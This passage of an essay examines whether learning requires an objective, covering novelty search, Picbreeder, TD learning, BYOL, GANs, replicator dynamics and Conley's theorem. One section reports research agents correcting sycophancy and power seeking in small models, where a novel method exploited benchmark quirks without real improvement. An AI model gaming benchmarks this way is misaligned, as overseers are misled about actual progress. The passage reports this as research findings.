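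The simplest remedy is to add the two scores. Liu and colleagues give the general form:

combined score = w × task score + (1 − w) × novelty

With *w* = 0.5, a strange robot with a task score of 0.2 and a novelty of 0.8 has a combined score of 0.5, while a familiar one with a task score of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.1 has 0.35. Once the strange behaviour becomes common and its novelty falls to 0.1, its combined score drops to 0.15 and the robot that is better at the task scores higher. Lehman and Stanley report that in Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining novelty with the goal found more exact ones.

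Quality-diversity search makes a different compromise. It collects many kinds of behaviour and keeps the best example of each. MAP-Elites, introduced by Mouret and Clune in 2015, is the best-known version:

1. The designer divides the space of behaviours into cells, such as the squares of a maze.
2. The algorithm tests a candidate, gives it a task score and finds its cell.
3. If the cell is empty, or the candidate scores better than the current occupant, the candidate moves in.
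4. The algorithm picks an occupant of any cell, makes a slightly changed copy, and tests that.

The task score is used only to compare robots in the same cell. A robot in a distant corridor doesn't compete with the robot in the dead end beside the exit, so it survives and can lead to something better. Go-Explore, which did so well at Montezuma's Revenge, used the same principle by keeping the best route to each place it had reached.

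Quality-diversity search still depends on how the designer chooses to describe behaviour, and the number of cells rises quickly as the description gains dimensions. With ten divisions per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and six give a million. But of the three approaches, it best fits the maze results, because it uses the goal only to choose between robots that do the same thing, and the goal is a poor way to choose between robots that do different things.

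### Picbreeder

The other main evidence against objectives comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each visitor saw 15 images, picked the ones they liked as parents, and got 15 offspring. Visitors could publish their results, and others could continue breeding from them. The site had no overall target, although individual users sometimes had one in mind.

A small neural network drew each picture. Given a point's position and distance from the centre, it computed the point's brightness or colour. Some neurons computed functions that easily produce regular patterns, such as a sine wave for repetition or a bell curve for symmetry. NEAT made the random changes.

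The best-known result is a skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them weren't trying to breed a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six Picbreeder images and made each one the target of an automatic search. The search used the same algorithm and kind of network as Picbreeder, but it selected the pictures that most resembled the target. Each search ran for up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures in each.

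| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections in the original network | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

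Each failed run tested about 4.5 million pictures. The skull's line of descent on Picbreeder involved about 1,100.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would have made the search less successful, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and an accurate measure would have rejected them. To check that their measure could guide a search at all, they supplied the right network structure for the simplest image and left only the connection strengths to find, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

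A more serious problem is that the two searches had different standards of success. Picbreeder's users found thousands of interesting images, and any of them would have counted. The automatic search had to reach one image that the researchers had picked afterwards. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that people who come to the site with a target in mind often find it frustrating, and that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. They conclude that we should judge such a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That may be right for a creative process, but it doesn't help someone who needs a specific image. The maze experiment is better evidence about reaching a specific goal, because novelty search reached one the researchers had set in advance.

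People also selected the images on Picbreeder. Their taste steered the search, though it was not a written objective, and it may have favoured images that were easy to build on. Without them, the same algorithm could not have distinguished a promising pattern from a blob. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combines human selection with novelty search and objective-based search, partly because novelty search on its own searches unproductively in unrestricted domains.

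### The same skull from two different networks

The re-evolved crescents and simple patterns looked right, but their networks were several times larger than the original networks. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because a search for resemblance fixes one part of the picture at a time, and each fix adds a little structure to the network.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained by gradient descent. They rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a network with the same structure, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture, which it did almost perfectly.

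This qualifies Woolley and Stanley's result, because a method with a fixed target reached the skull. It needed the layered structure, and failed with the network in its original form. Whether a target can be reached therefore depends on the method and the network as well as on the target.

The two networks produced the same picture in very different ways. Their only inputs are positions, so any neuron's response can be shown as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons showed irregular patches, and the two sides did not match until the final layer.

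Kumar and colleagues then varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one connection made the skull open and close its mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the whole image. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. The contrast remained when they varied combinations of connections, so it doesn't seem to depend on how one examines the network.

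Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as symmetry, several times in separate pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They compare the first to a program full of copied and pasted code, and the second to a program that defines each function once and reuses it.

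Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training for a fixed objective tends to produce disorderly representations. They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetric long before any looked like a face, so the skull could build on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized only for a match to the finished picture, which didn't require finding the symmetry first.

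But the comparison can't show that the missing objective was the cause, because Picbreeder also had human selectors and networks that started small and grew. Growth alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the same growing algorithm produced Woolley and Stanley's bloated networks. The selectors' influence is harder to rule out. Kumar and colleagues cite research that links people's sense of beauty to symmetry and other regularities. If users preferred symmetric pictures, they were rewarding the same property that the researchers later found in the networks.

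### Does this happen in large models?

The evidence for large language models is indirect, because nobody can display everything such a model does as one picture. Kumar and colleagues instead looked for skills that work in one setting and fail in another. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave a wrong total every time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator that OpenAI released in 2025 could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. The researchers also cite studies of the inner workings of language models, which found that models often do arithmetic with a collection of approximate rules rather than one general procedure.

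GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model may have unified its ways of counting, or that it may have seen so many examples that the fractures no longer show. The hypothesis is hard to refute from a model's answers, since a model with internal fractures could answer correctly or incorrectly.

They do make one broader prediction, that fractures will do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which would be surprising if fractures crippled all work at the frontier. The automated scientists that chose their own topics mostly produced minor variations, as the hypothesis would suggest, although there are several other explanations.

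The published follow-ups come partly from the same researchers. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the orderly networks are better at learning something new without losing what they know. Their simplest example is the function |x|, which turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 unchanged. A network can compute it in a unified way as

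|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

with one connection that sets the slope on both sides. They trained this network on positive numbers only, first to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and then to raise it again. After 20 such cycles, they tested it on the negative numbers. The shared connection had kept the two sides together, so the network had forgotten little. Networks that had learned |x| by ordinary gradient descent handled the two sides less coherently, and training on one side damaged the other.

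The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones when the researchers repeatedly opened and closed the skull's mouth or changed the butterfly's wings, again training on only part of the picture. Most of these changes came from varying the Picbreeder networks, which gave them an advantage. But they also forgot less in two tests where the changes came from a separate image editor. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, which supports the idea that a compact, shared structure protects them.

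The benefit has limits. When Lehman and Stanley trained the networks to paint an X on one side of the skull, the Picbreeder network also forgot badly. In the |x| experiment, training on a jagged target that shared nothing with the original function made the unified network's forgetting worse. An orderly network seems to keep what it has learned only when the new task fits the way it has organised the old one. These networks are also very small, and the experiments don't show how much forgetting in large models has the same cause.

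*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote, found that a learner may be able to get orderly structure by adding another objective, without giving up its original one. The paper's "unified factored organizer" is a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network trains on two losses, one for the task and one for activity that the organizer can't reconstruct well. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the second loss favours them.

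With this addition, a network trained by gradient descent to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed visibly more regular internal patterns. Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small language-model-style network on division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 hours. Networks often memorise the examples in such problems long before they can solve new ones. With the organizer, the network reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay, the standard method, alone. (This counts only the steps of the main network, and the organizer has to train as well.)

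The extra loss is a form of compression, which Schmidhuber has long proposed as a general learner's goal. Kumar and colleagues warn that compression isn't enough by itself, because the shortest description of one skull might not include a separate control for opening its mouth. Still, the result weakens the case for abandoning objectives. Picbreeder showed that orderly networks exist and that a search without a fixed target can find them, but gradient descent may also produce them if its objective rewards order directly.

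### A novelty filter for AI researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested novelty on a more practical problem. They assigned teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct faults in small language models. The agents proposed and tested training methods to try to raise the model's score on a set of benchmarks. Left to themselves, they kept returning to the same ideas. For sycophancy, a model's habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques.

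Chen and colleagues then added a filter and repeated the search for these two faults. A separate model with web access rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100, and the agents could test only those that scored above 60. On the benchmarks, the filtered search beat the unfiltered one for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Ideas from experienced human researchers scored 36 and 41.

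A separate audit of the models in simulated conversations found the opposite pattern. The novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking. On sycophancy, where it had won on the benchmarks, it was worse than the ordinary method and barely better than no training, so a novel method can exploit a benchmark's quirks as easily as an obvious one can.

Across ten faults in the same study, teams did not get better results just by exploring a wider range of methods. When Chen and colleagues started five agents from five different human ideas, the agents searched more broadly at first, but they had converged again after about 20 methods, and their final scores were no higher.

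The filter also differs from novelty search because the agents still pursued the benchmark score. They ignored it only when deciding which ideas to test, and used it to choose among the results, much as quality-diversity search does within a cell. The experiment suggests that an agent's obvious ideas can crowd out better ones, but it ran only one filtered search for each fault, so it can't show how often that happens.

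## Can something learn when there is no function that it improves?

Novelty search ignores the task but still maximises novelty. Some common learning methods don't follow the slope of any function, even an implicit one. Some of these methods still improve something, while others don't.

### A test for hidden objectives

Suppose a learner has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and the loss 2a² + 3ab + 2b². Gradient descent changes them in proportion to

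change in *a* = −(4a + 3b)

change in *b* = −(3a + 4b)

Raising *b* by 1 lowers the update of *a* by 3, and raising *a* by 1 lowers the update of *b* by 3. The two numbers match because each comes from differentiating the loss with respect to both *a* and *b*, and the order doesn't matter.

If the updates follow the gradient of a smooth loss, with any number of parameters, then parameter *j* affects the update of parameter *i* exactly as much as parameter *i* affects the update of parameter *j*. Conversely, if these effects are equal for every pair at every setting of the parameters, the updates are the gradient of some function. So if the effects differ for even one pair at one setting, the updates can't be following the gradient of any smooth loss.

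### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, fails this test. It estimates the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there on. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, gives the update for an agent that moves from state *s* to state *s′* and receives reward *r*. In the simplest case, with a separate estimate for each state, it is

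V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where α is the learning rate. The estimate for *s* moves towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for *s′*. The update ignores the fact that the estimate for *s′* will change as well.

Take three states that the agent visits in a loop, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, with a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the step from 3 back to 1. The correct values are about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. Each state accounts for a third of the visits, so the average updates are proportional to

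change in V₁ = ⅓ (0.9V₂ − V₁)

change in V₂ = ⅓ (0.9V₃ − V₂)

change in V₃ = ⅓ (1 + 0.9V₁ − V₃)

| | Effect of V₁ | Effect of V₂ | Effect of V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the update of V₁ | −0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
| On the update of V₂ | 0 | −0.33 | 0.3 |
| On the update of V₃ | 0.3 | 0 | −0.33 |

Raising V₂ by 1 raises the update of V₁ by 0.3, but changing V₁ has no effect on the update of V₂. Because these effects differ, no objective has these updates as its gradient. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for TD learning that uses linear formulas instead of a table of values.

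The method still works. If all three estimates start at 0 and each moves halfway to its target in every round, their distance from the correct values falls from 5.79 to 5.49 and then to 5.21. To see why it keeps falling, write e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the errors. With small steps, the sum of their squares changes at the rate

⅔ × [0.9(e₁e₂ + e₂e₃ + e₃e₁) − (e₁² + e₂² + e₃²)]

The three products never add up to more than the three squares, so the rate is negative until every error is zero. The distance is therefore a potential, even though the updates don't follow its gradient and the agent can't calculate it without knowing the answer.

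Ollivier proved that TD learning does follow a gradient when the agent's moves are reversible, meaning that in the long run it goes from one state to another as often as it goes back. If the agent in the example moves at random to either of the other two states, each cross-influence is ⅓ × ½ × 0.9 = 0.15 in both directions, so the table is symmetric. Here TD learning lowers a weighted sum of two squared errors, one in the values and one in the differences between the values of neighbouring states.

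The loop's table is the random walk's table plus a remainder, in which each entry of 0.15 has a −0.15 opposite it. The remainder only pushes the estimates at right angles to the direct line to the correct values, so they take a curved path but still get closer. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) generalizes this by proving that, on average, TD learning with linear formulas follows a "splitting" of the gradient of a quadratic function, even when the moves between states aren't reversible.

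TD learning generally doesn't follow the gradient of any function, so it can diverge even in fairly simple cases when a neural network replaces the table, as Ollivier points out. The guarantee for reversible moves rarely applies outside navigation problems. Researchers have therefore designed variants that perform gradient descent on an explicit objective.

### Does a potential make the method a gradient after all?

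In one sense it does. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that if small updates lower some loss, they can be written as

update = −M⁻¹ × gradient of the loss

where M is a matrix that determines how to measure distance between settings of the parameters. "Steepest" means the largest fall per unit of distance, so changing the measure changes which direction is steepest. As long as the update makes an angle of less than 90° with the ordinary downhill direction, some M makes it the steepest way down.

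In the three-state loop, the first updates change only V₃, while moving straight toward the correct values would raise all three estimates. These two directions are about 50° apart. According to a formula from Shoji and colleagues, even the suitable M that weights directions most evenly gives squared distance about 7.7 times as much weight in one direction as in another.

The result also covers rules that sometimes raise the loss. If the loss is always lower after every 100 steps, for example, then its average over 100 steps falls at every step, and this average can serve as the loss. But M can be different at every point and every moment, and constructing it requires already having a loss that the rule lowers. The theorem therefore can't be used to discover what a learner is improving. A rule that fails the symmetry test can't be following an ordinary gradient, but a potential may still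 exist.

### Two networks that teach each other

BYOL, a method for learning from unlabelled photographs, came out of a surprising experiment. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, trained one network to predict the outputs of another whose random weights never changed. They then tested both networks by training a simple classifier on their outputs. It identified 1.4% of photographs correctly with the random network and 18.8% with the network that had learned to predict it. BYOL repeats this with a teacher that improves along with its student:

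1. It makes two versions of a photograph by cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours.
2. The online network processes one version and predicts the target network's output for the other.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the online network to reduce the prediction error.
4. Each weight in the target network moves slightly towards the matching online weight, by 0.4% of the gap at the start of training.

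The classifier's accuracy rose to 74.3%, a record at the time for this kind of training with a network of that size.

If both networks gave the same output for every photograph, the prediction error would be zero, but they would have learned nothing. Grill and colleagues never saw BYOL collapse like this. Step 3 lowers the error, but step 4 follows a different rule, and they hypothesise that no single loss has a gradient that gives both steps.

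The symmetry test supports them. Each online weight affects only its counterpart in the target network, always by the same small fraction, while each target weight affects many online weights, by amounts that depend on the photographs. The two sets of influences could therefore match only by coincidence.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a potential in a simplified relative of BYOL that learns to describe the states of a small world. They proved that the descriptions can't collapse if the predictor is always fully trained. Under the same assumption, they found a quantity that measures how much the descriptions capture about which state follows which. This quantity never falls if moves between any two states are equally likely in both directions, though it can stop short of its maximum. Without that symmetry,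 it can fall. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the quantity a Lyapunov function, the mathematical term for a potential, and concedes that the assumptions are "quite strong and impractical". The proof therefore doesn't extend to BYOL as people use it.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applies a similar method to language models. It reports that a teacher that never changes gives stable but poorer results, while a model that serves as its own teacher amplifies small random fluctuations until training diverges. A slowly moving average of the student worked best as the teacher. But learning from unlabelled photographs doesn't require a separate teacher. *LeJEPA* (2025) trains without one, and without a predictor, by adding one term to the loss that prevents collapse.

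### Players with opposite goals

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains two networks together. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each network has its own loss, but they have no shared loss.

Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, reduce the problem to two players with one number each. The first controls *x* and has the loss *xy*, and the second controls *y* and has the loss −*xy*. If both follow their gradients,

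change in *x* = −y

change in *y* = x

The cross-influences are −1 and 1, as far from symmetric as they can be. With infinitely small steps, the players circle the point (0, 0) forever, and x² + y² stays constant. With steps of 0.1, the distance from the centre grows by about 0.5% per step. Both players then drift away from the only point where neither could do better, even though each follows its own gradient exactly.

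Most training of this kind mixes the two patterns. Letcher and colleagues split the table of cross-influences into a symmetric part, which behaves like ordinary descent, and an antisymmetric part, which produces rotation. They used the antisymmetric part to correct the updates. When a small GAN had to reproduce 16 clusters of points, ordinary training failed completely and the corrected version succeeded quickly.

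Without a common objective, progress also has no obvious measure. The losses of a GAN's two networks are a poor guide to the quality of its images, so people have to look at the images. Letcher and colleagues put curiosity-driven agents in the same category. The agent is rewarded for finding prediction errors, while its world model is trained to eliminate them, so even a system with an intrinsic reward may have no single function that it improves as a whole.

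### Rock-paper-scissors

Evolution can produce the same circling that gradient descent produces in the *xy* game, where both players have a loss. Biologists model selection with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of this equation to compare game-playing programs.

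Let R, P and S be the shares of a population that play rock, paper and scissors. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the average payoff is always 0, and the growth rates are

rock: S − P

paper: R − S

scissors: P − R

If the shares are 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, rock is shrinking at 10%, paper is growing at 30% and scissors is shrinking at 20%. These rates add up to zero whatever the shares are, which keeps the product of the three shares constant. The population therefore follows a closed curve, with paper displacing rock, scissors displacing paper and rock displacing scissors until the shares return to their starting values.

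Suppose a continuous quantity depends only on the shares and never falls. After one cycle the shares return to their earlier values, so the quantity does too. If it had risen during the cycle, it would have had to fall again, so it must stay constant along each cycle. The population is always shifting towards whatever beats its current mix, but these shifts don't increase any such quantity.

An observer could still learn from the population. Each move's share averages exactly one third over a full cycle, and playing each move a third of the time is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit. A player who kept a running average of the shares would approach this strategy, although the population itself never settles into it.

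### When selection does raise fitness

If each type instead has a fixed fitness, whatever the others do, then under the replicator equation average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a result that goes back to the biologist Ronald Fisher. The average therefore stops rising only when there is no variation in fitness left. In a population split equally between two types with fitnesses of 1 and 2, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average initially rises by 0.25 per unit of time.

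Average fitness also rises if the two sides receive the same payoff whenever they meet. The payoff table is then symmetric, much like the table of cross-influences for a gradient. In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the payoff table is antisymmetric and average fitness stays constant.

The result also assumes that offspring are exactly like their parents. If everyone has a fitness of 2 and mutation turns 1% of the offspring into the weaker type, average fitness falls. A changing environment can also lower it. Selection therefore has a potential only under special conditions, and fitness in nature often depends on what others are doing.

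Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, go further and argue that evolution isn't mainly a process of maximising. Organisms have to meet minimum conditions for survival, such as staying within a range of temperatures, and those that do can spread into different niches. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and no common scale ranks one above the other. This is a good argument against treating evolution as a climb towards one optimum. But evolution could still have a potential, meaning some quantity of the whole system that keeps changing in one direction, because a potential doesn't need to rank species.

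### Conley's theorem

In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley proved that these examples cover the general case for processes that run continuously, without randomness, in a bounded space. As *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) summarises the theorem, every such process consists of a recurrent part and a part that behaves like a gradient. A state is recurrent in Conley's sense if occasional nudges can bring the process back to it, however small we require the nudges to be. Some function falls everywhere in the gradient-like part and stays constant on each connected piece of the recurrent part.

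| Process, with very small steps | What recurs | What runs downhill |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the price of apples by gradient descent | The correct price | Every other guess |
| TD learning in the three-state loop | The correct values | All other estimates |
| The *xy* game | Everything | Nothing |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Every mix of strategies | Nothing |

Many processes both settle and repeat. A pendulum clock, for instance, settles into the same regular swing from almost any starting swing, then repeats it indefinitely.

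For processes of this kind, the theorem implies that if a learner changes permanently, so that even tiny nudges wouldn't return it to its earlier ignorance, some function of its state must change in only one direction. The theorem doesn't identify this function, which may have nothing to do with skill.

Game theorists took up Conley's work because learning in games often fails to settle. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. According to *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022), standard dynamics generally don't converge to equilibria in which players randomise, even when one side's gain is the other's loss. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) adds that proofs of convergence mostly cover special classes such as potential games, which have a hidden common objective. *Nash, Conley, and Computation*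 constructs a game in which no continuous process can lead from every starting point to an equilibrium. That game is degenerate, so the proof doesn't rule out a process that works for almost all games.

Omidshafiei and colleagues used the recurrent part to rank programs. Their method adds rare random mutations to a simulated population and measures the share of time the population spends playing each program. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy would get a third. This ranking doesn't need a single scale of quality, but a program's position depends on which rivals are in the population.

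### Worlds in which nobody writes a score

Researchers in artificial life have tried to get continuing evolution without a fitness function. The best-known early attempt is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray introduced around 1990. Ray wrote a short program that copied itself, released it into a computer's memory, and let copying errors produce variants. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray didn't score them. Parasites soon appeared, which were shorter because they used their neighbours' copying code, and then hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites.

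The programs had adapted to one another, which is learning in a loose sense, but they had learned only about copying in a crowded memory. Avida, a successor, gave its digital organisms tasks to perform on inputs, which brought back a designer's criteria. Zare (2026) notes in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* that most artificial evolutionary systems show an early burst of adaptation and then stagnate.

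Ray had to write the first self-copying program by hand. Hamidi and Deacon stress that evolution needs replication before it can start, and that people rarely see replication arise spontaneously. In *Computational Life* (2024), Alakuijala and colleagues found it arising in a computer. They filled a "soup" with short strings of random code, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. Almost nothing happened at first, but in many runs a string that copied itself over its partner eventually appeared and took over the soup.

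This shows that selection can begin without a fitness function or a designed ancestor. The programming language helped, because it included instructions for copying a single symbol from one place to another. Replicators did not arise in another very simple language the researchers tried. Where replicators did arise, the strings became better at persisting, and later replicators displaced earlier ones, but there was no outside world for them to learn about.

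### Genesis

In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) asked what keeps evolution going without a fitness function. Longer genomes take more resources to run, and agents that can't meet the system's resource limits die. One mechanism adjusts these limits to keep 70–90% of the population viable. Another prunes lineages that become dominant and brings back old genomes when novelty runs low.

In the first experiment, Sharma gradually removed external fitness in 12 runs of 10,000 generations. Seven runs stayed active, meaning that typically at least a tenth of genome changes lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true rate of staying active could be anywhere from about 30% to 82%. Removing either of the two mechanisms raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%. But in every successful run, the agents' complexity levelled off at about the same point.

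The second experiment let agents change their surroundings by releasing a long-lasting chemical. The chemical worked in ten runs, while in the other ten, agents incurred the penalty for releasing it but no chemical appeared. After 50,000 generations, the agents' behaviour was equally complex in both groups, scoring 0.068 on the same measure. The agents hadn't learned to use the chemical. A third experiment, which protected new kinds of agents from competition, showed early differences between the real and sham conditions, but it had only two starting points and ran for only 500 generations. No run met Sharma's criterion for open-ended growth.

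Genesis is also more directed than the phrase "without fitness functions" suggests. It selects survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stable interactions. One agent beats another if it is no worse on any of the three and better on at least one. Genesis never combines these measures into a single score, but Sharma chose them. Lasting genetic change is also weak evidence of learning, since a mutation with no effect can persist too.

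### RECLAIM

Zare proposes a more ambitious world called RECLAIM, which so far exists only on paper. Small neural networks would live on a grid through which streams of data flow, including text, number sequences, waves and pure noise. Each network predicts the data it will receive next. At every step it gains energy in proportion to

(size of the input ÷ number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error)

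multiplied by the volume of data, and pays for computation and upkeep. A network with enough energy reproduces with mutations, and one that runs out disappears.

With an input of 20 numbers, 5 active nodes and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 4 × 0.90 = 3.6. Using 10 nodes for the same prediction would halve the result. The world therefore rewards accurate prediction by small networks, which is close to rewarding compression. Noise gives no lasting reward because no network can predict it.

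Zare concedes that the energy rule formally acts as a fitness function, but likens it to gravity acting on an object rather than a teacher marking an exam. On this view, the rule doesn't represent anyone's intentions, so a network can't exploit a gap between the rule and what someone wanted.

Zare's own safeguards make this hard to accept. A network with a single active node and an error of 1 would get 20 × 0.37 = 7.4, twice as much as the good predictor. Zare regards such strategies as gaming the rule and sets the upkeep cost high enough to starve them, but in this example that would starve the good predictor too. The fix works only if the single-node network predicts much worse, with an error above about 1.7. More importantly, a tiny network that survives with bad predictions is a problem only if the designer wants a more capable one.

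Zare also expects curiosity to emerge, arguing that networks will gain more energy from new data than from familiar data. But the formula rewards current accuracy, not improvement, so a network gains more from a familiar, easy stream than from a new one it can't yet predict. Crowding provides some pressure to move on, because networks in the same place share its energy. Zare also proposes having networks feed on one another's outputs, so that they must keep adapting as those outputs change. This might produce lasting progress, or it might only produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Zare lists six predictions that an experiment could test, including avoidance of noise and growth in network size, but reports no results.

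### Searching for a better world

If one set of physical laws leads to stagnation, researchers can look for another, but they need a way to compare the resulting worlds. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares them using a neural network trained on images and text. One version of the search scores each world by how much its images, as the network represents them, keep differing from everything that world showed earlier. The search maximises this score, although nothing inside the worlds is scored. It found cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple local rules) that, much like Conway's Game of Life, kept producing new patterns.

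Sharma plans something similar for the next version of Genesis, where whole worlds will reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. Cisneros also developed a measure of complexity to find cellular automata that grow more complex on their own. To make such an automaton useful, Cisneros encodes words in its cells, runs its rule, and decodes an answer from the final state. The automaton has no objective, but the decoder has to be trained on examples with an ordinary loss.

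## Does everything that learns have an objective in some sense?

Everything that learns has an objective if Gershman is right to define learning as improvement on an objective, which distinguishes it from wear and tear. But the definition doesn't specify where the objective comes from. It may have to guide the process, as a loss guides gradient descent, or an observer may be able to supply it afterwards.

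### Can an observer supply the objective?

A new door hinge is stiff and loosens with use. The hinge gets better for years if the objective is a door that opens with little force, but worse if the objective is a door that hangs straight. An observer who is free to choose the objective can therefore say that the hinge is learning, and can no longer distinguish learning from wear and tear.

Human behaviour also looks good or bad depending on the objective. Gershman describes an experiment in which researchers put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. When told to fetch the stickers, all the young children walked straight to the box. When told to play, most walked along the spiral, which is a poor way to fetch stickers but may be a good game.

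But requiring a written objective would be too strict. Hamidi and Deacon discuss the immune system, which makes cells with partly random receptors. Cells whose receptors bind to an invader multiply, so the body learns to recognise substances that neither it nor its ancestors had met. Nobody wrote a formula for this, but the fit between receptor and invader causes the cells to multiply, whereas people's need for a straight door has no effect on how the hinge wears.

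### Every behaviour is the best at something

Finding an objective that fits a system's behaviour afterwards proves very little, because one always exists. Suppose a controller turns a lamp on or off in a world that alternates between day and night regardless of what the controller does. It has four fixed policies. The table gives each policy's average reward per step under three reward functions. The first gives 1 whenever the lamp is off by day or on by night, the second gives 1 for the opposite, and the third always gives 0.

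| Lamp by day | Lamp by night | Reward for a useful lamp | Reward for the opposite | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On | On | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A controller with crossed wires lights the lamp only by day. It gets no reward under the first reward function but is optimal under the second. The same method makes any fixed behaviour optimal in any world, by assigning a reward of 1 to exactly what the system does in each state. A reward of zero everywhere is even less informative, since it makes all four policies optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out in 2000, when they proposed algorithms for working out an agent's reward from its behaviour.

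Learning has a similar loophole. If the objective is defined as how far a system has changed in some direction, any change in that direction counts as improvement. If the objective can depend on the system's whole history, the change doesn't even need a direction. For example, a population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors counts as making steady progress if the objective is the number of cycles completed.

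The same problem came up in a debate about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. Coherence arguments start from agents whose preferences conflict. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a cent for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Some people concluded from this that capable AI would be goal-directed.

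Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this doesn't follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The agent that trades fruit in circles, for example, might prefer trading in circles.

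Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah's conclusion. An agent that mostly wants money, for example, has a reason to stop trading in circles once it notices the cost. But this reply works only if the agent already cares about outcomes, and the theorems don't show that it does. Ronny Fernandez, commenting on Shah's essay, accepts the argument as technically sound but adds that a system will seem goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is useful. That suggests a stricter test, based on how much a supposed goal helps an observer model the system.

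### A goal should be shorter than a list of responses

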